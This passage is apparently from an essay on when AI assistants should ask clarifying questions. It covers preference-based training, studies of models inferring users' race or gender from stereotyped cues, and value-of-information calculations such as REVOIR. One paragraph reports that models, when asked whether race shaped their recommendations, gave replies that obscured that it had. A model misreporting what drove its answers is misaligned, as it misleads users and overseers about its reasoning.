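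Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families. Suppose that 80 percent of raters each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain 20 points. Mentioning it then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80 percent of the ratings favour the reply that leaves it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

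Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, this kind of training ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count of a reply a is the average, over the possible alternatives b, of the probability that a rater prefers a to b:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The result depends on how often students choose a reply, not on how much better it is for them. The students who need the grant would make the same choice whether they stood to gain 20 points or a fifth of a point, so no method that uses only such choices can always find the reply with the highest average benefit.

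The training ranks replies by average benefit when disagreement is similar random noise around every reply. It fails to do so when a few people have much more at stake on one point, as someone with an allergy does at a team dinner. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences can let a small group with extreme views decide for everybody.

Researchers have proposed training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. The reward model had no information about which standard each rater used. In one version of the method, the text of the replies explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53 percent when the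 two were pooled. The method thus detected that the raters were applying different standards. The researchers used this to make the reward model more cautious about harmful replies, but an assistant might also treat a wide range of scores as a sign that people disagree on a point and that it should ask.

### Guesses from signs of group membership

An assistant that notices signs of a user's background may stop treating them as the average person and adjust its answers to the traits it infers. Researchers call this implicit personalization.

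Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied guesses from stereotypes using 14,000 conversations built from templates. A simulated user said hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or social class, and then asked for advice about six things in turn. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread, and others used items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small and now old.

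To find out what a model had inferred, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a trait from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian 7.4 percent of the time after neutral items and 98.8 percent of the time when the conversation contained stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6 percent.

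A developer who only asked the models directly would have missed this inference. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 percent of their answers. But the inference did affect other replies. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, when the user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

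Stating an identity reduced such guesses but did not eliminate them. In some conversations, users said they belonged to one group and then mentioned items associated with another. For several combinations of groups, the probe for Gemma matched the stereotype 56 to 74 percent of the time and what the user had said only 24 to 39 percent of the time. For Llama, the probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of cases. Gemma's replies also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often. In the dinner model, a strong prior could cancel out a user's answer because one detail was weak evidence about the other nine. That reason does not apply here, because the user had stated the fact being inferred.

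These conversations contain far more stereotyped items than most people would mention in a row, and a probe can detect information that has little effect on a model's replies. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied the replies themselves by sending seven widely used models about 120,000 artificial requests for recommendations of American universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or things associated with a group, and some gave no sign of it. They then used government statistics to find what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

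Users who said they were Black received recommendations for places with more Black residents or students. Indirect signs of race had a smaller effect. Mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a race changed the recommendations consistently, but dialect changed them only slightly and not always. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the replies tended to obscure that it had.

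White users received much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, and the default already suited them. Other users could say nothing and receive recommendations that suited white users better, or reveal their race and receive narrower recommendations. For Black users who stated their race, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8 percent of the Black population of the cities in question, while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro contained more than half. Removing signs of identity from a request therefore prevents stereotyping, but it leaves these users with a guess from the average, which suits white users better.

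A first name can be enough to prompt a guess. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández cite work by Pawar and others (2025) in which users with names common in some cultures received more stereotyped answers than others. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) mention that the bias is pronounced for Korean, Indian and Russian cultures.

Their own small study suggests that ChatGPT can carry an inference about a user from one conversation to the next. They stored opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination in its memory or custom instructions, then asked it eight questions about other subjects in new sessions. Accounts with typically Republican opinions got answers that mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those with typically Democratic opinions got answers that mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. An account with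 no stored opinions got answers closest to those for a Democratic user with custom instructions, so here too the default suited some people better than others. The study used only three accounts and one model, so it can show that this happens but not how often.

### Removing the signal inside the model

If a model's inference about a user corresponds to something in its activations, a developer may be able to remove it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández used their probes to push the activations towards the identity the user had stated, and this worked well. But when the user had stated no identity, they pushed towards "no information", and the models' replies mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

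In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in whether the user dropped hints about race, gender or age. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. They then measured the difference in the model's activations between the two dialogues in each pair. In the clearest cases, the larger this difference was, the more the recommended films changed, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the films in all five models tested, while hints that the user was white changed them in none, as one would expect if the default recommendations are already those for a white user.

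Yan and colleagues averaged these differences to find a direction in the model's activations associated with each trait, then removed that direction while the model was writing. At the strongest setting, this lowered the share of racially stereotyped films that Qwen3-8B recommended by about 9 to 13 percentage points. Telling the model to ignore demographics generally reduced stereotyping less, and with Mistral-7B it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Removing the directions lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

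The method was not precise, however. In 18 settings where users had hinted at two traits, it significantly reduced stereotyped content for the intended trait in seven, and only three of those seven showed no effect on stereotyped content for the other trait. It also cannot distinguish a stereotype from a real interest. Someone who mentions celebrating Kwanzaa may well welcome a film about it, and Yan and colleagues' dialogues changed the topic along with the hint.

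### How large the effect is in ordinary conversations

Several 2026 studies suggest that earlier experiments overstated how much models adjust to users' demographic groups in everyday use. The measured effect depends heavily on how researchers signal the group.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six kinds of cue to a user's age, gender or race in seven models, using tasks such as medical advice and judging who was at fault in a dispute. They tested each cue on 24 combinations of task and trait. The answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when the user stated the trait, but in one when the developer's instructions gave only a name. Real conversation histories, the most natural cue, produced significant differences in nine. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as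 a request for personalization, which would be reasonable if people mentioned their race or age only when it mattered.

The direction of a model's apparent racial bias can depend on which cue signals the user's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested three models, including GPT-5.2, with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled race and gender through names, past conversations or explicit statements, and race also through dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and kind of advice, one cue made the model appear to favour Black users while another made it appear to favour white users. A researcher who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32 percent of the time.

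Tonneau and colleagues also found that a cue can change a model's advice even if the model draws no conclusion about race. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from African American dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed that of the other two models. OLMo 2 was apparently responding to the wording itself. A developer could therefore remove every trace of inferred race from the model, and users could still receive worse advice because of their dialect.

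Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues looked for what else in a conversation might affect the advice in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026). They took more than 34,000 conversations between people and chatbots and added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most different groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. A much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, also had trouble working out who the users were. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

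The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. The model told people who had discussed luxury travel to ask for higher salaries, and people who had discussed budget travel or job hunting to ask for lower ones. Because younger users talk about job hunting more often, they received slightly lower salary recommendations as a group, even if the model had no information about their age.

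This is reassuring about stereotypes but not about guessing. Planning a cheap holiday is no reason for someone to ask for less pay later, whatever group they belong to. Telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. The study also only partly reflects ordinary use, because the participants were paid, many started from assigned prompts, and the researchers added the advice questions afterwards.

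Together, these studies make it look unlikely that a single ordinary conversation produces large demographic effects, at least for short factual advice. They are weaker evidence about open-ended recommendations, where Kantharuban and colleagues found clear effects, and about assistants that keep years of notes on someone. A user who has told an assistant their race, even once and for one purpose, may have given it the strongest cue.

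### When a group cue is fair evidence

Some adjustment to a user's group is welcome. Yan and colleagues point out that a child should get films suitable for children, and that removing signs of age from the model could remove this protection along with the stereotypes. Weeber and colleagues give a medical example in which extreme tiredness with nausea may not be an emergency for most men, but is a symptom of a heart attack for many women. In both cases the trait affects what a good answer is, so an assistant that ignored it in the name of equal treatment would serve people worse.

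A trait may also matter because the user has offered it as a reason. Kantharuban and colleagues contrast two students who ask about universities. One adds that they are Black, and the other mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. The first student probably wants the assistant to take race into account, and may be glad to hear about historically Black colleges. The second was describing their experience, so even if the assistant guesses their race correctly, it may be wrong to assume that race should decide where they apply.

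In other cases, an assistant predicts accurately but doesn't answer the user's question. Suppose women in some profession tend to settle for lower starting salaries than men with the same experience. An assistant could correctly predict that a particular woman would accept less, and advise her to ask for less. But she wanted to know what the job should pay, which doesn't depend on her gender. The advice would also help preserve the pattern the assistant learned from.

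Cases are harder when the trait is real evidence about what someone wants. For the team dinner, the assistant has a list of ten names. Suppose that 60 percent of people with certain surnames do not eat pork, compared with 5 percent of everyone else, and that two of the ten colleagues have such surnames. If the assistant ignores the names and orders pork for everyone, an average of 1.6 people will get a meal they can't eat. If it orders something else for those two, that number falls to 0.4, but an average of 0.8 people will get a substitute they didn't need.

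The guess from surnames is statistically sound and does better than the guess from the average. Refusing to use the names could arguably be worse for the people the refusal is meant to protect. Yet a colleague who eats pork and finds a special meal with their name on it has a fair complaint, because the assistant has judged them by their surname in front of the rest of the team. The same thing may happen to them at the next office that uses such an assistant, whereas a colleague with a common surname will never notice that the assistant guessed.

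An assistant needs a better reason to infer a preference from a person's group than from their own choices, though inference from a group isn't wrong in every case. Both kinds of evidence are statistical, and last month's order is only a guide to what the colleague will want on Friday. But that order records the colleague's own choice, and they can change the evidence by ordering something different, while they have no control over what other people with their surname eat.

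The strength of that reason depends on the alternatives. In an emergency with nobody to ask, a doctor or an assistant may have to rely on the best odds available. When a dinner is three days away, an assistant that can't ask can still order a labelled buffet, or state its assumption so that people can correct it. Guessing silently from surnames also conflicts with Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández's argument that users should know when a model has inferred their identity and be able to control whether it affects the answer.

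The assistant could use the surnames to decide whom to ask, but asking only those two colleagues would single them out almost as much as the special meals would. It would do better to infer from the same statistics that any team of ten probably includes someone who doesn't eat everything, and ask all ten. Each of them can answer a line on the invitation in a few seconds, and their answers will also reveal the nut allergy, which the assistant couldn't have guessed from a surname.

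## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Asking dinner guests about allergies is clearly worthwhile, but other questions are harder to judge. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, a question's worth is its value of information, meaning how much better the assistant can expect to do once it has the answer.

### What an answer is worth

Let d be a decision open to the assistant, w what the user wants, and U(d, w) how good the result of d is for a user who wants w. The value of information of a question with possible answers a is

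VoI = E_a[ max_d E[U(d, w) | a] ] − max_d E[U(d, w)]

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and max_d means choosing the decision with the best expected result. The term after the minus sign is the best result the assistant can expect if it acts now, on its prior. The term before it is the result the assistant can expect if it asks first, found by taking the best decision for each possible answer and averaging the results by how likely each answer is. The assistant should ask if the difference is larger than the burden of asking, measured on the same scale.

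Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), and it applies to any source of information, including weather forecasts. Washburn's *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?* describes a military model that chooses a plan for sending aircraft against targets. It scores each plan by the value of the targets hit minus the value of the aircraft lost. Without a forecast, the best plan has an expected score of 119.4. With one, the planner can match the plan to the forecast, and the expected score rises to 139.7. The forecast is therefore worth 20.3, and a planner who had to give up more than that to get it would do better without it.

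Suppose the assistant must choose between a Thai menu and a pizza menu for Friday's dinner. The right menu is worth 10 to the team and the wrong one 2, and interrupting the user with a question subtracts 1. The assistant is 80 percent sure that the team wants Thai. If it orders Thai now, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, it orders the right menu, and the value is 10 − 1 = 9. The answer adds 1.6, which is more than the 1 subtracted for interrupting the user, so the assistant should ask.

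A wrong order scores 8 points less than a right one, and asking a question loses 1 point. If the chance of error is e, the answer is worth 8e points on average, so the assistant should ask when 8e is greater than 1, or when the chance of error is above 12.5 percent. An assistant that is 90 percent sure should order without asking.

This assumes that the user knows the answer. A user who is guessing on behalf of nine colleagues may name the wrong menu one time in ten. The assistant then orders the right menu 90 percent of the time, for an expected result of 9.2, or 8.2 after subtracting 1 for asking. That is less than the 8.4 it could expect from ordering Thai without asking. If the user were wrong one time in five, the answer would be no better than the assistant's own guess, so it would have no value.

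### Whether the user can put a mistake right

The decision depends as much on what happens after a wrong guess as on how likely one is. If the user can swap the menus at a cost of 2, a wrong order ends up worth 8. If the wrong menu puts somebody in hospital, it might be worth −90. The assistant's confidence and the cost of the question are the same in every row of this table:

| Worth of a wrong order | Acting at 80% confidence | Asking first | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
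|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with no correction | 8.4 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 8, after a correction that costs 2 | 9.6 | 9 | 50% |
| −90 | −10 | 9 | 1% |

When a mistake is this easy to correct and there are only two menus, asking never does better than ordering the likelier one and letting the user object, because the chance of error is at most 50 percent. But when a mistake is worth −90, the assistant should ask even if it is 98 percent sure.

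Easy correction only helps if the user notices the mistake in time. Suppose the user catches half of the wrong orders. A wrong order is then worth 5 on average, and acting at 80 percent confidence gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, the same as asking. Users are more likely to catch an error if the assistant states its assumption, so acting on a stated assumption can be better than asking even when a silent guess would not be.

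A safe option also lowers the value of a question. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone on the team is allergic to nuts. A menu with satay is worth 10 if nobody is allergic and −90 if somebody is, while a menu without nuts is worth 8 either way. Without asking, the satay menu has an expected worth of 0, so the assistant should order the safe menu and expect 8. If it asks, it can order satay nine times in ten and the safe menu otherwise, for an average of 9.8. The answer adds 1.8, so the assistant should ask if the interruption subtracts only 1. But if the team liked the safe menu nearly as much as the satay, making it worth 9.5, the answer would add only 0.45. The assistant should then leave out the nuts without asking, even though the danger to an allergic colleague is the same.

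### What overconfidence costs

All these calculations use the assistant's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model puts its chance of being right about the Thai menu at 95 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent. It calculates that ordering without asking will give an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6, which is better than the 9 it would get by asking, so it orders. The actual average is 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4. The model has applied the rule correctly but loses an average of 0.6 per order compared with asking.

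A developer could easily build such a model by accident, for example by using the consistency of its answers as a measure of its confidence. The digital twins described earlier repeated their own answers far more often than they matched the person's, so this measure would have made them overconfident.

Poor calibration does harm only when the estimated and true probabilities of being right fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. A model that estimates 85 percent but is right 80 percent of the time loses nothing, because it asks in either case. An underconfident model that estimates 80 percent but is right 95 percent of the time asks needlessly, which also loses 0.6 per order.

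When stakes are high, small calibration errors can cause large losses. Suppose a wrong order is worth −90. A model that estimates a 99.5 percent chance of being right calculates an expected 9.5 points from acting, so it acts without asking. If it is actually right 95 percent of the time, it averages 5 points and loses 4 per order by not asking. Its estimate is off by only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 15 in the ordinary dinner, but the loss is nearly seven times as large. The error is also harder to detect, because the model gets only about one order in twenty wrong, compared with four in twenty in the ordinary dinner.

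### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

The user who ordered dinner certainly wanted something. LookOut, the program that offered to schedule meetings from email, had to allow for users who wanted no help at all. Horvitz therefore gave each of its three options two values between 0 and 1, according to whether the user wanted an appointment. These invented values show how the method works:

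| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, filling it in has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.8p, asking has 0.8 + 0.1p, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.6p. The program should do nothing when p is below about 29 percent, ask when p is between about 29 and 86 percent, and fill in the appointment when p is above about 86 percent.

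The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else. If the value of an unwanted action falls from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is at least about 89 percent. A larger screen lowers this threshold because an unwanted window covers less of the user's work. Failing to help is worse for a user in a hurry, and if the value of failing to help falls from 0.4 to 0.1, LookOut should start asking at 20 percent instead of 29. Some users may find questions so irritating that both values of asking drop by more than 0.2. For these users, LookOut should either act or do nothing, but never ask.

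Users could change LookOut's default values or set the two thresholds directly, which is easier for most people than rating six outcomes. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets the thresholds implicitly accepts some set of values for the outcomes.

### Informative answers that change nothing

Many systems choose questions by a simpler standard, how much the answer will reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy, which for possibilities with probabilities p_i is

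H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of what the user wants, minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer:

EIG = H(w) − E_a[H(w | a)]

This formula does not include the result. Washburn illustrates the problem with a tank that has a 90 percent chance of being an enemy's and a 10 percent chance of being friendly. Its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. Learning whether the number is odd provides 1 bit of information, while learning whose tank it is provides 0.469 bits. A commander who chose questions by information gain would therefore ask about the serial number first, even though it has no bearing on whether to shoot.

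The dinner has the same problem if the team is equally likely to want red napkins or white ones and nobody will enjoy the meal less with the wrong colour. The figures for the allergy are those of the satay example:

| Question | Information gain | Value of information | Value minus a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red napkins or white? | 1 bit | 0 | −1 |
| Is anyone allergic to nuts? | 0.469 bits | 1.8 | 0.8 |

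Some systems use an entropy threshold: they keep asking until uncertainty falls below a fixed level. If an assistant applied a threshold of half a bit to each open point, it would ask about the napkins and not about the nuts. With a low enough threshold, it would ask about the nuts too, but it would still ask about the napkins. The threshold also stays the same whether the user can correct a mistake without losing anything or cannot correct it at all.

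Reducing uncertainty works better as a goal when every remaining possibility would lead to a different result. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) use it in such cases in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. In their method, a language model writes several candidate questions and a set of possible solutions that fit everything the user has said so far. It then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were right, and asks the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly. With twenty solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten and ten gains 1 bit of information, while one that splits them eighteen and two gains 0.469. A question with more possible answers can gain more, and asking the user to pick one of the twenty would gain 4.3 bits. But the user would have to read all twenty, so Kobalczyk and colleagues favour questions with few answers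 and an even split.

They tested the method on a ten-round version of Twenty Questions in which the model had to guess an animal. With the method, the model found the animal sooner than when it wrote a single question, or wrote five and chose the one it thought best. On programming tasks, the questions were test cases, such as what a function should return for a certain input. After four questions, more of the model's programs passed the hidden tests with the method than when the model chose the test cases unaided. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and current models may gain even less.

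In the game, the method worked best when it treated all the animals as equally likely. Using the model's own probabilities made the questions clearly worse. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the model's prior was biased, and such a prior could distort a calculation of a question's value. But the game may exaggerate the problem. The researchers picked the fifteen animals arbitrarily, so a prior that favoured familiar animals had little chance to help. An assistant ordering an office dinner would ignore useful evidence if it treated pizza and oysters as equally likely choices.

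Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness as its information gain minus its cost, but every question in their experiments has the same cost, so cost cannot affect which one the model asks. They acknowledge that the method also doesn't determine when to stop asking. That would require weighing bits of information against the user's trouble, and some bits matter more than others, such as one about a nut allergy compared with one about napkins.

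More recent systems still use information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to ask questions by rewarding it when an answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. On simulated retail and airline service tasks, this improved the success rate by 3.7 percent over asking nothing and added 0.3 steps per task. The goals in these tasks consist mostly of details the agent needs, such as which order to change, so most of the uncertainty a question could remove was relevant.

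### Estimating uncertainty from imagined answers

Zhang and Choi come closer to measuring how much a question would help. They want to give each request a score that rises with the expected benefit of clarifying it, so that a system can ask about the requests with the highest scores. A model may be uncertain because the request has several readings, or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer under any of them. Asking the user helps only with the first kind of uncertainty, so the score has to distinguish the two.

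IntentSim has a model write a clarifying question and generate ten possible replies. A second program groups replies that mean the same thing, and the method scores the question by the entropy of the groups. For example, when someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model's question is whether they mean awards won or nominations. If 80 percent of the replies say awards won and 20 percent say nominations, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the replies about the word "trunk" in a sentence to translate split 60–40 between part of a car and a large box, the entropy is 0.97 bits, so the system would ask about the trunk first.

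Zhang and Choi tested this on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how often each method gave a higher score to a request that clarification would help with than to one where it would not help, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. IntentSim's results ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. It had the best result in four of six combinations of model and task, but none of the methods was good. In the most favourable case, GPT-3 answering questions, asking about the 30 percent of requests that IntentSim scored highest brought 49 percent of the improvement from asking about all of them. A simpler method, which measured how much the model's own answers varied, achieved the same result there.

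The models are now several generations old and newer ones may well do better, but the logic of the score has not changed. Zhang and Choi assume that each reply to a question leads to a different correct response, as it does for the Grammys. IntentSim would give a high score to the question about napkins even though that assumption fails there.

Their experiments also show that an answer can make a model's choices worse. Two Llama 2 models chose the right translation of an ambiguous sentence 50 percent of the time without clarification and only 41 to 43 percent with it. The questions and answers were good, since the program that wrote them could see the possible translations, but the models were poor at translation. This can't happen in the formula, where the value of information is never negative because an ideal decision-maker can ignore an answer that doesn't help.

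### REVOIR, step by step

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the full calculation to requests in ordinary language. Their system, REVOIR, needs no extra training, because a language model supplies all the quantities in the formula. When it answers questions, it works like this:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes five candidate intents, meaning things the user might have had in mind. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the system rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
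2. It drafts an answer and grades the draft against each intent. The weighted average of the grades, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each question and each intent, it simulates the reply of a user with that intent, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and grades it. The average grade, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
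4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, the system asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it gives its answer.

If the user can reply to a wrong answer with a correction, the system adds a term to the value of acting. To calculate this term, it simulates the correction, estimates how good a second attempt would be, and multiplies the net benefit by the chance that the user will need to correct it. It takes this chance to be 1 minus the largest weight it gives any intent, so a largest weight of 0.8 means a 0.2 chance of correction.

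Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of the same program that chooses questions by information gain, so that they could compare the two standards with everything else unchanged. They show that if the grade is replaced with the logarithm of the probability that the system assigns to the user's intent, the value of a question becomes its expected information gain. Information gain is thus the right measure for an assistant whose only task is to know what the user wants.

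They first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several possible meanings each. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, and a grading model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer was final. A "tight" or "loose" budget refers to how many words the user would read or write in each message at no cost:

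| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, tight budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, loose budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Model decides for itself whether to ask | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, tight budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loose budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Model told the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

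The differences in correctness are small, but there was little room for improvement, since even a model given the right answer scored only 0.619. The number of questions differs much more. With a loose budget, the information-gain version asked about nine questions and did no better than REVOIR did with two. It kept asking because further questions could still reduce its uncertainty about the user's meaning, even when that no longer improved the answer. REVOIR's advantage over letting the model decide for itself whether to ask is less striking. With a tight budget, REVOIR asked half as many questions for nearly the same correctness, but it used about four times as much text, most of it in simulations that the user never sees.

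REVOIR also asked fewer questions when correction was easy, as in the dinner example. With the loose budget, letting the user reject an answer took it from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, and correctness rose slightly. The system with an entropy threshold went from 3.9 questions to 9.9 questions and 2 corrections. With the tight budget, REVOIR asked half as many questions when the user could reject an answer, but questions and corrections together slightly exceeded the number of questions it had asked before.

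The household tests in ADAPT, an existing benchmark, are closer to the team dinner. An agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of these preferences the agent satisfies. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent for users whose preferences it had seen as examples and 56.0 percent for new users. A model that earlier researchers had trained further on examples of when to ask satisfied 44 percent. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions and had to ask them all before starting to cook, while the other agents could ask along the way.

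REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points. That agent collected far more answers, so REVOIR's choice of questions cannot fully explain the difference. REVOIR keeps a separate list of possible preferences for each part of the task and updates it after every reply, which probably helped it use what it learned. Without the examples of other users, it satisfied about 50 percent of preferences, the same as the agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the threshold for asking so low that an expected improvement of 0.05 percentage points would justify a question, but REVOIR still asked few because it predicted that most further answers would change almost nothing.

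### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether reasoning longer before replying leads a model to notice that a request is ambiguous and informally calculate whether to ask about it. They used GPT-5.4-mini, which has five settings for reasoning effort, and let it decide when to ask. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

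When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film instead of asking which one they meant. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than those of any system that asked questions. The grading didn't penalise length, so listing three other actors alongside the right one didn't lower the score.

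Like the nut-free menu, such a list is a safe response that makes asking less valuable. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) develops this approach, in which a model lists several readings of a request and answers each one. This can help users who don't know enough to answer a clarifying question, because they may still recognise the reading they meant. For a question about a film, reading four names takes hardly more effort than answering a clarifying question, but ordering four dinners to cover every possibility would be harder to justify.

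### What the calculation needs and seldom has

The calculation first requires a trustworthy prior, including a complete list of what the user might want. REVOIR considers five intents generated by a language model, and if the real one is missing, it can give a high probability to a wrong one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only the later film will not detect the ambiguity, so it will calculate that asking a question has no value.

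Tang and colleagues estimate which answers a model knows by having it list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and then answer that question afresh. If the model gives the same answer again, they count it as known. Larger models knew more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of knowing them all. The method can show that a model knows of two readings and ought to ask which one the user means, but it cannot reveal a reading the model has never come across.

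*value of information four examples*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the same difficulty about people choosing a career. The calculation assumes a complete and unbiased model of the choice, but finding the options may be harder than choosing among them. An assistant with a short list of possible intents may therefore do better to ask an open question, such as what the dinner is for, even though it can't simulate an answer it hasn't thought of.

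Washburn notes that someone also has to put a value on every outcome in the calculation, and that the number of outcomes can grow explosively. In the dinner example, changing the value of a wrong order from 2 to −90 moved the break-even point from 12.5 percent to 1 percent, and no user has told the assistant either number. Rough values are often enough, though. If the chance of error is 20 percent and asking loses 1 point, the assistant should ask whenever a mistake would lose more than 5 points. It has to recognise that an allergic reaction is much worse than the wrong pizza, but it doesn't have to decide whether the reaction is worth −90 or −9,000.

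How much a question burdens the user is usually an assumption as well. In the CondAmbigQA test, REVOIR applied no penalty to a message within the word budget, so ten short questions counted as no more of a burden than one, though real users would probably disagree. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticises earlier work for overlooking the long and frustrating conversations that clarification can cause. The replies in REVOIR's tests also came from simulated users, although REVOIR kept its lead in most conditions when a fifth of the replies were unhelpful, such as "Just go with your best guess." Measuring the actual burden requires studies of people.

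A good decision may require looking more than one question ahead, but REVOIR looks only one ahead. It can therefore miss the value of answers that matter only in combination, which Boutilier warned about. Suppose pizza is worth 6, and a sushi dinner is worth 10 if everyone eats fish and the user agrees to go over the budget, but 0 otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and each question asked subtracts 0.5 from the result. After one favourable answer, sushi has an expected value of only 5, so the assistant would still order pizza. If it looks only one question ahead, it concludes that neither question is worth asking. But if it asked about fish, and then about the budget only if everyone eats fish, the dinner would have an expected value of 7. Subtracting an average of 0.75 for the questions leaves 6.25, which is better than pizza.

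Looking ahead also matters when the assistant can reuse an answer. An assistant that is 95 percent sure of the Thai menu gains only 0.4 from asking about one dinner, too little to justify the question. If the same team eats together every month and its tastes don't change, the answer could be worth up to 4.8 over a year.

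## What a question costs the person, and when to ask it

The dinner calculations subtracted 1 point whenever the assistant asked a question. That number was invented, and it stands for several burdens that vary separately. When the assistant asks whether the team would prefer Thai food or pizza, the user has to read the question, think and type an answer. If they had gone back to other work, they have to interrupt it and find their place again later. The assistant can't order dinner until they reply, which may take ten seconds, or two hours if they are in a meeting. They may also resent having to make a decision they thought they had handed over.

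Some answers give away private information. If the assistant asks who can't eat nuts, the user has to put a colleague's health information into a company's records to answer. The assistant can instead ask what the food must not contain, and learn what it needs without a name or a diagnosis. It could also avoid asking by searching the user's messages for the word "allergy", but that would intrude on their privacy too.

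### Interrupting someone who is busy

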